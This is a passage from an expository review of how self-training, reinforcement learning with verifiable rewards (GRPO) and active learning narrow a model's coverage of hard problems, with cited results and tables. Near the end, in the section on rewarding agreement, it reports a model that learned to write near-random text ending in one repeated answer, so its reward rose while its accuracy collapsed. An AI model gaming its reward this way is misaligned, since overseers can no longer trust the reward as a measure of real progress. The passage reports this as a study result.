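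Several later versions use the wrong solutions. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), V-STaR learns from them to build a better verifier. Quiet-STaR makes a different change, having the model write short pieces of reasoning as it predicts each token of text. *HS-STaR* (2025) describes a variant that pairs a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and trains the model to prefer the right one. A problem with no right solutions can't supply a pair, so it still drops out. *Phantom Gains* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning also uses failures, since its updates make wrong answers less likely, while filtered self-training ignores them.

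### What eight attempts can find

When a model samples k solutions to a problem with pass rate p, pass@k is the chance that the problem gets into the training data, and k × p is the average number of correct solutions.

| Pass rate | At least one correct in 8 | Average correct in 8 | At least one correct in 128 | Average correct in 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 4 | 100% | 64 |
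| 0.1 | 57% | 0.8 | 100% | 12.8 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.08 | 72% | 1.3 |

With eight attempts, the hardest of these problems is missing from the training data 92% of the time. Even when it is included, it has far fewer solutions than the others. If the three kinds of problem are equally common, the easiest supplies 82% of the kept solutions, the middle one 16% and the hardest 1.6%.

Making 128 attempts gets most of the hardest problems into the data, but those percentages stay the same because every average grows 16-fold. Developers can change the percentages by limiting how many solutions they keep per problem or by giving hard problems more attempts than easy ones.

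Real problem sets are often this uneven. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), a model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost never solved about 18%. *Aryabhata* (2025) describes a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model attempted each question four times and failed all four attempts on 31,470 questions, which the developers left out of fine-tuning and used only for reinforcement learning. A model that solves a question 25% of the time would still fail four attempts in a row 32% of the time, so some of these questions were probably only moderately hard.

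In theorem proving, nearly all of a model's attempts at unproved statements can be wasted. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, studied a model that had proved about 11.4% of the statements in a large training set. When the model retried those it hadn't proved, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts succeeded, or about one in 19,000.

### Four models over four rounds

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, measured what this does to training. They used four models, small and old by current standards, and six mathematics datasets. Three of these, GSM8K, AQuA (multiple-choice questions) and MATH (competition problems), supplied the training problems. In the first round, each model learned from the worked solutions that came with the datasets. In the next three rounds, it trained only on its own correct solutions.

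One version of the loop made eight attempts per problem. Another made up to 128 on any problem that the model got wrong more than half the time. For Llama2-7B, this took about seven times as many attempts in total. The scores below are averages over test questions from the three training datasets:

| Model | Coverage, 8 attempts | Coverage, up to 128 | Score after round 1 | Score with 8 attempts | Score with up to 128 |
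| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% | 80.7% | 21.00 | 21.53 | 23.84 |
| Llama3-8B | 68.6% | 88.7% | 37.27 | 36.87 | 37.55 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 79.8% | 92.2% | 50.01 | 52.22 | 52.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9% | 85.1% | 28.27 | 25.22 | 28.32 |

With eight attempts, self-training helped two models and hurt the other two. Mistral-7B lost three points. Llama3-8B's average barely moved, but its score rose from 57.47 to 59.14 on GSM8K and fell from 14.96 to 11.70 on the much harder MATH, as one would expect if hard problems had dropped out of its training data. Llama2-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B improved on both benchmarks, so the pattern isn't universal.

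Mistral-7B's loss may come partly from missing solutions. The first round gave the model a worked solution to every problem, but later rounds gave it none for the 38% it couldn't solve. To test the effect of these gaps, Ding and colleagues restored the original solution for each problem that the model had failed on every attempt. Scores improved for every model and every number of attempts they tried.

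A smaller share of the models' own solutions than of the original solutions answered the harder MATH problems. The models' solutions were also shorter, with lengths peaking at around 200 tokens, and had lower perplexity, meaning their wording was easier for a language model to predict. The training data changed in these ways even though the only test for keeping a solution was a correct final answer.

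### Hints that cover more problems but teach less

Extra attempts are expensive, so Ding and colleagues also tried four kinds of hint. They gave hints on problems that the model got wrong more than half the time, with up to eight more attempts each:

- The correct final answer.
- The full worked solution.
- Feedback on the model's failed attempt, written by a larger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct.
- The first steps of the worked solution, with more steps added after further failures.

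These are the results for Llama2-7B:

| Method | Coverage | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hint, 8 attempts | 52.6% | 21.53 |
| No hint, up to 128 attempts | 80.7% | 23.84 |
| Correct answer | 99.0% | 23.44 |
| Full worked solution | 99.9% | 24.32 |
| Feedback from a larger model | 96.3% | 25.00 |
| First steps only | 82.0% | 25.91 |

Showing the model only the first steps of a solution led to a higher score than showing the full solution, even though it left 18% of the problems out of the training data and the full solution left out almost none. First steps beat full solutions on all four models, and were the best of the four hints on every model except DeepSeek-Math-7B, where feedback did slightly better. On Llama2-7B, they also scored two points higher than the 128-attempt version, which covered almost the same share of problems.

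This is probably because a model can copy from a full solution. Ding and colleagues found that a model shown one often skipped steps and wrote fewer than the original had. The hint isn't there during training, so the model learns to jump to conclusions it couldn't have reached alone. A model shown only the first steps has to work out the rest.

First steps did not always have an advantage over full solutions on the hardest problems. Llama2-7B gained mostly on GSM8K, where it scored 40.18 with first steps and 36.16 with full solutions. On MATH, its scores were nearly equal, at 6.44 and 6.48. The other three models gained between one and two points on MATH with first steps.

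### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A problem can also count as covered because the model guessed the right answer. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right 83% of the time. Coverage figures that include multiple-choice questions, as Ding and colleagues' do, are therefore too high.

Lucky guesses damage the data for hard problems more than the data for easy ones. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 80% of its attempts at an easy five-option question and on 2% of its attempts at a hard one, and guesses otherwise. The answer check keeps every sound solution and a fifth of the guesses. Guesses then make up about 5% of the kept solutions to the easy question and about 91% of those to the hard one. Making more attempts at the hard question adds more bad solutions without changing that percentage.

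Zelikman and colleagues tried to solve more problems by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. The model reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on those answers made it perform worse. Its written working on addition problems eventually turned into nonsense.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much incorrect solutions reduce the benefit of self-training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to program, using 1,300 of its own programs, and varied the share that passed every test. The model's success rate rose by 7.39 points when all of the programs were correct, 3.59 when half were, and 1.89 when a quarter were. The gain was roughly proportional to the number of correct programs, so an incorrect program mostly just took the place of a correct one.

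The loss of correct programs mattered much less. Hiding three quarters of each problem's correct programs changed the result by only 0.03 points when the total number of training programs stayed the same. But this removed the same share from every problem, so it doesn't show that a team can safely lose every solution to its hard problems.

Newer pipelines check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for agents that act in the physical world. Its developers use filtered self-training between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model makes four attempts at each question, and a second model scores the reasoning and rejects shortcuts. To avoid lucky guesses, the developers favour questions on which the retained attempts agree.

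Requiring attempts to agree also biases the data against hard problems. All four attempts are correct 66% of the time when the pass rate is 0.9, but only 0.4% of the time when it is 0.25. Attempts can also agree on a wrong answer. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found problems that a model usually got wrong, with nearly the same wrong answer each time.

### Later tests of the same effect

In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) found the same narrowing in models that reason about images. They ran five rounds of self-training on Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-4B. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but for the Qwen model, 51.1% of the kept solutions came from the easiest level and about 1.5% from the hardest.

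The solutions to the hardest problems also shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens. They went from the longest of any level in the first round to the shortest in the fifth, while solutions to the easiest problems stayed about the same length. The model was therefore training on less and less of the long reasoning it needs for hard problems.

Guo and colleagues then repeated solutions until every solved problem appeared equally often. The hardest level's share of the data rose to only 6.6%, against 24.8% for the easiest, because problems the model never solved had no solutions to repeat. The Qwen model's average score rose from 41.36 to 42.28. Starting new attempts partway through the model's own successful solutions to hard problems raised it to 43.94.

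Plain self-training with eight attempts per problem still raised the same model's average from 31.18 to 40.98, so a loop can produce a much better model even as its training data narrows.

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, asked what kind of problems account for gains like this. They trained Mistral-7B for up to five rounds and selected test problems that a later version solved but the first-round version had failed. When they gave the first-round version up to 64 attempts at each problem, it solved nearly all of them. The later rounds had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. Its solutions also became less varied from round to round.

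Wu and colleagues also trained the model on GSM8K and tested it on MATH algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. They measured the gap between the easiest and hardest levels as the difference between the two success rates divided by the success rate on the easiest level. The gap widened, which they read as improvement on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but this measure can rise without any loss on hard problems. If the easy rate goes from 40% to 50% and the hard rate stays at 10%, it rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

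*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found similar results when it tested several kinds of self-training, including one that moved from easy problems to hard ones. It concludes that a model with no outside signal may bring out abilities it already has, but doesn't reliably learn to solve much harder problems.

### Loops that keep improving

There are also clear exceptions. Zhou and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write complete video games from short descriptions, and kept those that launched without errors. With eight attempts per task, the model produced at least one such game for 48 of the 111 training tasks in the first round, 77 in the second and 101 in the third. For types of game the model had never trained on, the share of games that launched rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. The share of these tasks with at least one working game in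 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%.

This may have worked because the tasks were hard for the same reason. Before the loop began, 815 of the model's 888 games for the training tasks failed, all because of code the game engine couldn't read. Learning to avoid such errors on one task would help on all others. The team also kept the original example games in the training set in every round, so no task disappeared from it.

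But a game that launches may not match its description. A separate AI judge found that 5.0 of every 100 games did both before the loop, and 14.4 did after three rounds. Together with the launch rates, these figures imply that the share of launched games that matched their description fell from over half to about a third.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) dropped the correctness check in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. The Apple team had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained them on nearly all of the solutions, right or wrong. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench, a competition programming test, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Its chance of solving the hard problems within five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

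If solutions aren't checked for correctness, each problem supplies one solution however hard it is, so the mix of problems can't narrow. It is more surprising that training on wrong solutions helps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how they sampled, with an adjusted temperature and a cutoff that removed unlikely tokens. At many points in a program only one token is correct, and training on these samples made mistakes there less likely. At points where several approaches could work, the model's output stayed varied. The result covers a single round of self-training, and on an older version of the benchmark, one of the six models did slightly worse when allowed five attempts.

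In contrast, Lee and Liang (2026) found in *Self-Verified Distillation* that unchecked solutions did harm. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got worse when they trained it on all of its own programs, but improved when they kept only the programs it approved after judging its own work. The same method raised the model's scores on two difficult maths competitions by 10.0 and 6.7 points. The two studies used different models and sampling settings, so it is hard to say which difference explains the opposite results for unchecked code.

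Lee and Liang's strictest filter applies three checks five times each and rejects a solution if any of the 15 judgements is negative. If the judgements were independent and each approved a correct solution 99% of the time, 86% of correct solutions would pass. If each approved a correct solution 90% of the time, which might be more typical of a hard problem, only 21% would pass. Lee and Liang found that strict checking could leave too little training data unless the model made more attempts.

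Self-training over many rounds needs more than a good filter. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL* describes a theorem prover that kept improving over dozens of rounds. Its developers filtered out proof steps the model could predict very easily and very surprising ones, which were often needlessly complicated. Whenever progress stalled, they had the latest model solve all the past problems again, replaced the old proofs with a smaller selection of the new ones, and retrained from a general-purpose model. Performance dipped after each restart, then passed its earlier peak. They argue that a model gets stuck in one style of proof, and that restarting lets it find others.

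Another approach is to supply problems just beyond the model's current ability. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learned to solve arithmetic problems and mazes far harder than their original training examples by labelling slightly harder ones in each round. Adding a digit makes an arithmetic problem slightly harder, but most subjects have no such easy way to increase difficulty gradually.

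Dong and Ma had their model write new mathematical statements related to ones it had already proved, then try to prove them. To teach it to write useful statements, they trained it on those it had proved in at most a quarter of its attempts, and gave more weight to statements resembling the unproved ones in the original set. The model proved at least 47% of its own statements, so it had plenty of new proofs to learn from.

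The model trained with Dong and Ma's method eventually proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 original statements, while the best earlier result from ordinary self-training was 13.2%. Another team produced that earlier result, but Dong and Ma's method also improved faster when they ran both methods from the same saved models. Still, more than 70% of the original statements remained unproved after 241 million attempts.

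## Whether reinforcement learning shrinks the set of solvable problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) learns from a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, unlike filtered self-training. An automatic checker grades several attempts at each problem, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. OpenAI and DeepSeek used this method at large scale for their first reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

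Reinforcement learning creates a data loop even though the problems usually come from a fixed set, because the model trains on its own attempts, which change as the model changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that the model's current ability determines both which problems affect an update and which solutions the update reinforces.

### Groups that give no gradient

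A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. With eight attempts and rewards of 1 or 0, the advantages are:

| Correct attempts | Group mean | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
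| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the model. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

A problem with pass rate p therefore produces a gradient with probability 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This probability is 99% at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 8% at 0.01 or 0.99, so GRPO, unlike filtered self-training, gets few gradients from the easiest problems as well as the hardest. When a hard problem is solved once in eight attempts, that success gets a large advantage of 2.65.

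However, each update changes the whole model, including how it handles problems that gave no gradient. If training on other problems lowers a hard problem's pass rate from 1% to 0.1%, the model will hardly ever produce the success that could raise the rate again. Shen and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on cryptarithms, sums in which letters stand for digits. Progress largely stopped within 150 steps, as the share of training problems with mixed groups dropped to zero. The model solved 31.8% of the test puzzles, compared with 58.6% when the team also trained it on its saved correct solutions.

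### More reliable, but on fewer problems

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR training, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks ranging from school problems to the AIME competition. They also tested models on programming and on problems with pictures.

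In all three areas, the trained model scored higher at pass@1, but the original model overtook it as k grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems when both models had 128 attempts at each problem.

They also followed a GRPO run over time, training the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems with eight attempts each:

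| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss of 5.2 points at pass@256 amounts to about 43 of the 821 test problems. Most of the loss, 4.4 points, came after step 150. Over the same steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems.

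Algorithm choice seems to matter less than training length. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms. The comparison appears to be from around step 150, since its GRPO figures are identical to those in the table. Three algorithms slightly beat the original model's test pass@256, and the worst was about two points below it.

Average scores don't show which problems a model gained or lost through training, but results for individual problems do. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In one section of a programming benchmark, the original model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original had not solved.

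With so many attempts, the original model might have guessed some answers correctly. To check, the team read its solutions to the GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 out of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

Three remedies failed to close the gap. Using 32 attempts per problem in training instead of eight improved pass@k slightly. Sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature, so that its output was as varied as the original model's, also helped a little. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Training on solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

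Newer studies have found the same crossover. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small maths model answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. The original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. But GSM8K is fairly easy for a model specialised in maths, so this result provides little evidence about the hardest problems. The same paper also finds that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

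### Learning and forgetting in the same run

A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model couldn't solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

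They blame this on training too long on problems the model can already solve. A problem with one success in eight attempts has an estimated pass rate of 1/8, which makes a success in 256 attempts practically certain. Further training can make the model more reliable on that problem, but the problem already counts as solvable. The estimate is rough, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1% will sometimes produce a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 92%.

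Over 20 passes through the training set, the share of problems with seven or eight successes rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. On two difficult benchmarks, the last three quarters of training (passes 5 to 20) raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. GRPO would learn nothing from these problems because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves zero when every attempt gets the same reward. Their formulation gives wrong attempts a reward of −1. Without the subtraction, this can push the model away from failed answers and towards others, even when it has no correct solution to imitate.

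Shen and colleagues separated learning from forgetting by comparing each problem's current pass rate with the best it had reached at any earlier checkpoint:

change in pass@1 = gain up to the best point − loss since the best point

Averaged over the test problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 28.2 points on competition maths but then lost 17.5 of them, for a net improvement of 10.7. Mixing the model's stored correct solutions into training reduced the gain to 22.1 points but also cut the loss to 4.5, for a net improvement of 17.6. Pass@64 was also higher with the stored solutions, at 75.5% compared with 68.8% without them.

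They also tested whether the order of the data causes some of the forgetting. They collected the successful solutions from reinforcement learning runs and fine-tuned the original models on them, once in the order they were generated and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting than the shuffled order in all six set-ups, and a lower pass@64 in five. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on programming, pass@64 was 71.2% in the original order and 77.6% with shuffling. Both versions used the same solutions, so the difference came from their order.

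### Training that reaches new problems

The best-known counterexample to Yue and colleagues is NVIDIA's Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), also from 2025. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the original model did badly, particularly a kind of two-dimensional letter puzzle. Shen and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning likewise raised pass@64 on logic puzzles and cryptarithms, but lowered it on maths and programming.

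More training steps alone don't explain ProRL's success. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run whose score on competitive programming suddenly dropped. The team recovered by resetting the optimizer and the reference policy, which is a saved copy of the model. Training penalises the model for moving away from this copy. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers ProRL, this penalty eventually outweighs the reward if the copy stays fixed. A more recent copy lets the model keep changing. Even so, NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL stagnated or got worse after thousands of steps. BroRL, the follow-up method, increases the number of attempts per problem.

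Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test by inventing a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, based on an old computer game, so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Plain GRPO did not improve the model because every attempt in every group failed.

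They then trained in two stages. For about 100 steps, they gave a program partial credit for each test case it passed. This led the model to occasionally write a fully correct program, though less than 1% of the time. They then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then suddenly climbed, and the trained model solved every test puzzle. A team that had stopped after 300 steps would have concluded that the puzzles were beyond the model.

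This shows that reinforcement learning can make a previously unsolvable kind of problem solvable, at least when a check can give partial credit, but not that the new ability transfers widely. In separate tests, trained models did well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on combinations of known skills, but badly on tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests that whether a model gains new abilities from reinforcement learning depends on the skills it already has. A model that had already learned the component skills learned to combine them, and it stayed ahead of the version without reinforcement learning at up to 512 attempts. When the model lacked those skills, the version without reinforcement learning caught up by 32 attempts.

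Training on a few solutions from a teacher can also increase the number of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find those at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 such problems before continuing with GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

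That average is small, but the results vary widely between models. In Cai and colleagues' benchmark results, plain reinforcement learning raised mean pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this is noise, since two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but a general rule that reinforcement learning narrows coverage, or that it widens it, would be wrong for one of these models.

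The guided method had losses too. The original models left 538 problems unsolved in total, and training made 226 of them solvable. That would leave 312 unsolved, but the total after training was 350, so about 38 problems that the original models could solve must have become unsolved.

The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and most of the later experiments used models with 14 billion or fewer, so these experiments don't show what happens in the largest models.

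### A theorem about shifting weight

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives conditions under which some loss is unavoidable. The theory treats a language model as a fixed set of strategies, each with a weight, meaning the probability of using it. These weights are the same for every problem. The pass rate on a problem is then

pass rate = sum over strategies of (weight × the strategy's success rate on that problem)

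Training multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(τf), then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Here f is the strategy's average success rate over all problems, and τ measures the amount of training. Ferbach and colleagues' selection rule for generated images has the same form, with samples in place of strategies.

Suppose strategy A always solves 90% of the problems and never the rest, while strategy B always solves the other 10% and none of A's. The model starts with weights of 0.70 and 0.30. Enough training to take them to 0.95 and 0.05 multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 8. The last row of the table shows what happens after the same amount of training again:

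| Weights of A and B | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Chance of a success in eight attempts at a B problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 66% | 99.97% | 100% | 94% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 86% | 95.6% | 100% | 34% |
| 0.994 and 0.006 | 89.5% | 91.0% | 98.1% | 5% |

The first stretch of training raises pass@1 by 20 points and lowers pass@16 by about 4.4. The second raises pass@1 by only 3.5 points and lowers pass@16 by another 4.6, much like the late training in the experiments by Yue and Chen. The pass@256 column shows that the B problems are still solvable at weights of 0.95 and 0.05, but they take more attempts. By the last row, a group of eight attempts at a B problem will usually contain no success, so these problems rarely give a gradient.

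Liu shows more generally that if every strategy is the only one that can solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the pass rate on at least one problem. Giving more weight to one strategy means giving less to another, which lowers the pass rate on the problems only that other strategy can solve. The result also holds if other strategies can sometimes solve those problems, as long as each strategy is much better than the others on some problems.

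Raising success on some problems without lowering it on any other is impossible if and only if every problem can be given a positive weight so that all strategies are equally successful overall. In the example, counting each B problem nine times does this.

### Where the theorem stops applying

If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, shifting all the weight to it costs nothing. It isn't enough for each strategy to be the best at something, as Liu shows with three strategies and three problems:

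| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Problem 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Problem 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each strategy is best on one problem. But if a model splits its weight 60–40 between strategies 1 and 2, moving all of it to strategy 3 leaves the pass rate on problem 1 at 0.96, raises it on problem 2 from 0.94 to 0.96, and doubles it on problem 3. A strategy that works well across the problems can therefore replace two that are each best on one, without lowering the pass rate on any of them.

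The assumption of shared weights is more doubtful. A language model's approach can depend on the problem it is given. If it could identify every B problem, it could use A on A's problems and B on B's and solve everything at the first attempt. Liu proves that no pass rate falls when each problem has a completely separate strategy, rewards are right-or-wrong and updates are exact. Real models are between fully shared and fully separate strategies, so the loss in pass rates depends on how well a model can match problems to strategies.

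The theorem also assumes that each strategy's success rate stays fixed and that no new strategies appear. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of solvable problems is therefore built into the model's assumptions. The robot puzzles are a clear counterexample outside the model, because training raised the pass rate from zero to nearly 100%.

Even when some loss is unavoidable, the pass@k curves cross only if the loss reaches the hardest problems. Liu examines published figures for a Qwen2.5 model on competition maths. The GRPO-trained model's lead over the original shrank from 14.9 points at pass@1 to 3.0 at pass@64, and at pass@256 it was 0.8 points behind. On an easier benchmark, the curves did not cross within 256 attempts. These results fit the theory but don't test whether the problems the model lost depended on separate strategies.

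Nor does separating the problems protect the best answers when rewards are graded. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analyse REINFORCE, the simpler algorithm that GRPO builds on. In an invented example with one problem and three possible answers, a single update with a learning rate of 1 has this effect:

| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
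| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 1.0 | 10% | 9.7% |
| Good | 0.9 | 70% | 74.1% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 16.2% |

The average reward rises from 0.73 to 0.76, but the best answer becomes less likely. REINFORCE changes an answer's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The good answer is so common that its score rises more than four times as much as the best answer's, and the probabilities of the other two answers fall.

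Huang and colleagues prove that this can become severe. A model that starts with at least a one-in-six chance of giving the best answer can end up with a tiny chance, and may need exponentially many updates to recover. A penalty for distance from the original model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the model improve. Resetting the reference policy does prevent it, because a strong penalty can then keep each stage of training close to the last while the model still moves a long way over many stages. This gives a reason for ProRL's resets. It may also help explain why Sun and colleagues' model got stuck when trained only on partial credit, though they didn't test this.

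### Evolution strategies and GRPO

Some of the narrowing may come from how GRPO searches for improvements. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, an older method that doesn't compute gradients through the model. This method adds random noise to a model's weights to make many slightly different copies, measures how much reward each copy earns, and moves the original towards the copies that did well.

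The copies succeed on different problems, which raises the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If one copy always solves a problem and another never does, taking one attempt from each guarantees a success. Two attempts from a single model with a 50% pass rate produce at least one success only 75% of the time. Ba and colleagues prove that the updated model can keep some of this advantage, but only if the update preserves enough of it.

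Both methods used the same amount of computation, with 32 noisy copies of the model for evolution strategies and eight attempts per problem for GRPO. Three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters trained on GSM8K, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on harder problems. GRPO had the larger average gain at pass@1 in both settings. But after the GSM8K training, it scored below the original model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies improved on the original model's average on all three measures in both settings, and beat GRPO at pass@16 and pass@32.

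So pass@1 can improve without a loss at pass@32. But the comparison stops at 32 attempts, so it can't show whether the hardest problems stayed solvable. Evolution strategies also can't learn from a problem that every copy fails, because it adds zero to each copy's reward. Ba and colleagues tried running one method after the other to combine GRPO's gains on single attempts with the broader coverage of evolution strategies.

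### Rewarding agreement instead of correctness

RLVR needs an answer key or a set of tests. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced these with a vote in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model attempted each problem 32 times, and every attempt that gave the most common answer earned a reward of 1.

Under this system, a hard problem can produce a gradient even if all 32 attempts are wrong, but that gradient favours the most common wrong answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. An answer key would reward the right answer and make it more common, whereas the vote will usually reward the wrong answer and make the right one less common.

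At first, the method worked about as well as training with correct answers. The model's peak accuracy on held-out competition problems was roughly double the original model's. In training on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached.

The model's accuracy on the test problems then fell sharply, while its reward for giving matching answers shot up. It wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the problem, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers match. The same collapse happened on an easier training set after more than two passes through the data.

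This failure is much worse than the gradual loss of coverage in ordinary RLVR, and it can't be detected from the training reward, because the reward goes up. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at the peak, and a small set of problems with known answers is enough to find it.

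## What active learning misses when it asks for uncertain examples

Shafayat and colleagues' vote-trained model collapsed because nothing corrected answers that were common but wrong. Buying a correct answer for every problem would have prevented this, but labels are often expensive. Active learning usually spends a limited labelling budget on the examples the current model is least sure about, whereas score-based filtering keeps the examples that score highest. But active learning can still narrow the data, because selecting by uncertainty misses examples where the model is confident and wrong.

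### The loop, step by step

Pool-based active learning starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Pick a few examples at random and have people label them.
2. Train a classifier on all the labels so far.
3. Score each unlabelled example by how unsure the classifier is about it.
4. Have people label the most uncertain example, or a batch of them.
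5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Choosing examples this way is called uncertainty sampling. The least-confidence score picks the example whose most likely label has the lowest probability, while the entropy score uses the probabilities of all the labels. With two labels, both pick the example closest to 50–50.

Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose that examples lie along a line and a single threshold separates the two labels perfectly. The learner can request the label of the middle example, then of the middle example in whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. Dasgupta calculates that about 20 labels chosen this way can give the same accuracy as a million random ones.

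### A group the learner never asks about

Real data is rarely so tidy. In Dasgupta's main example, the data lies on a line in four groups, and no threshold gets everything right. A classifier labels everything to the left of its threshold "−" and everything to the right "+". His error figures fit this layout:

| Group, from left to right | Share of data | True label | Errors with the threshold in the middle of group 3 | Errors with the threshold between groups 1 and 2 |
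| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | − | 0 | 0 |
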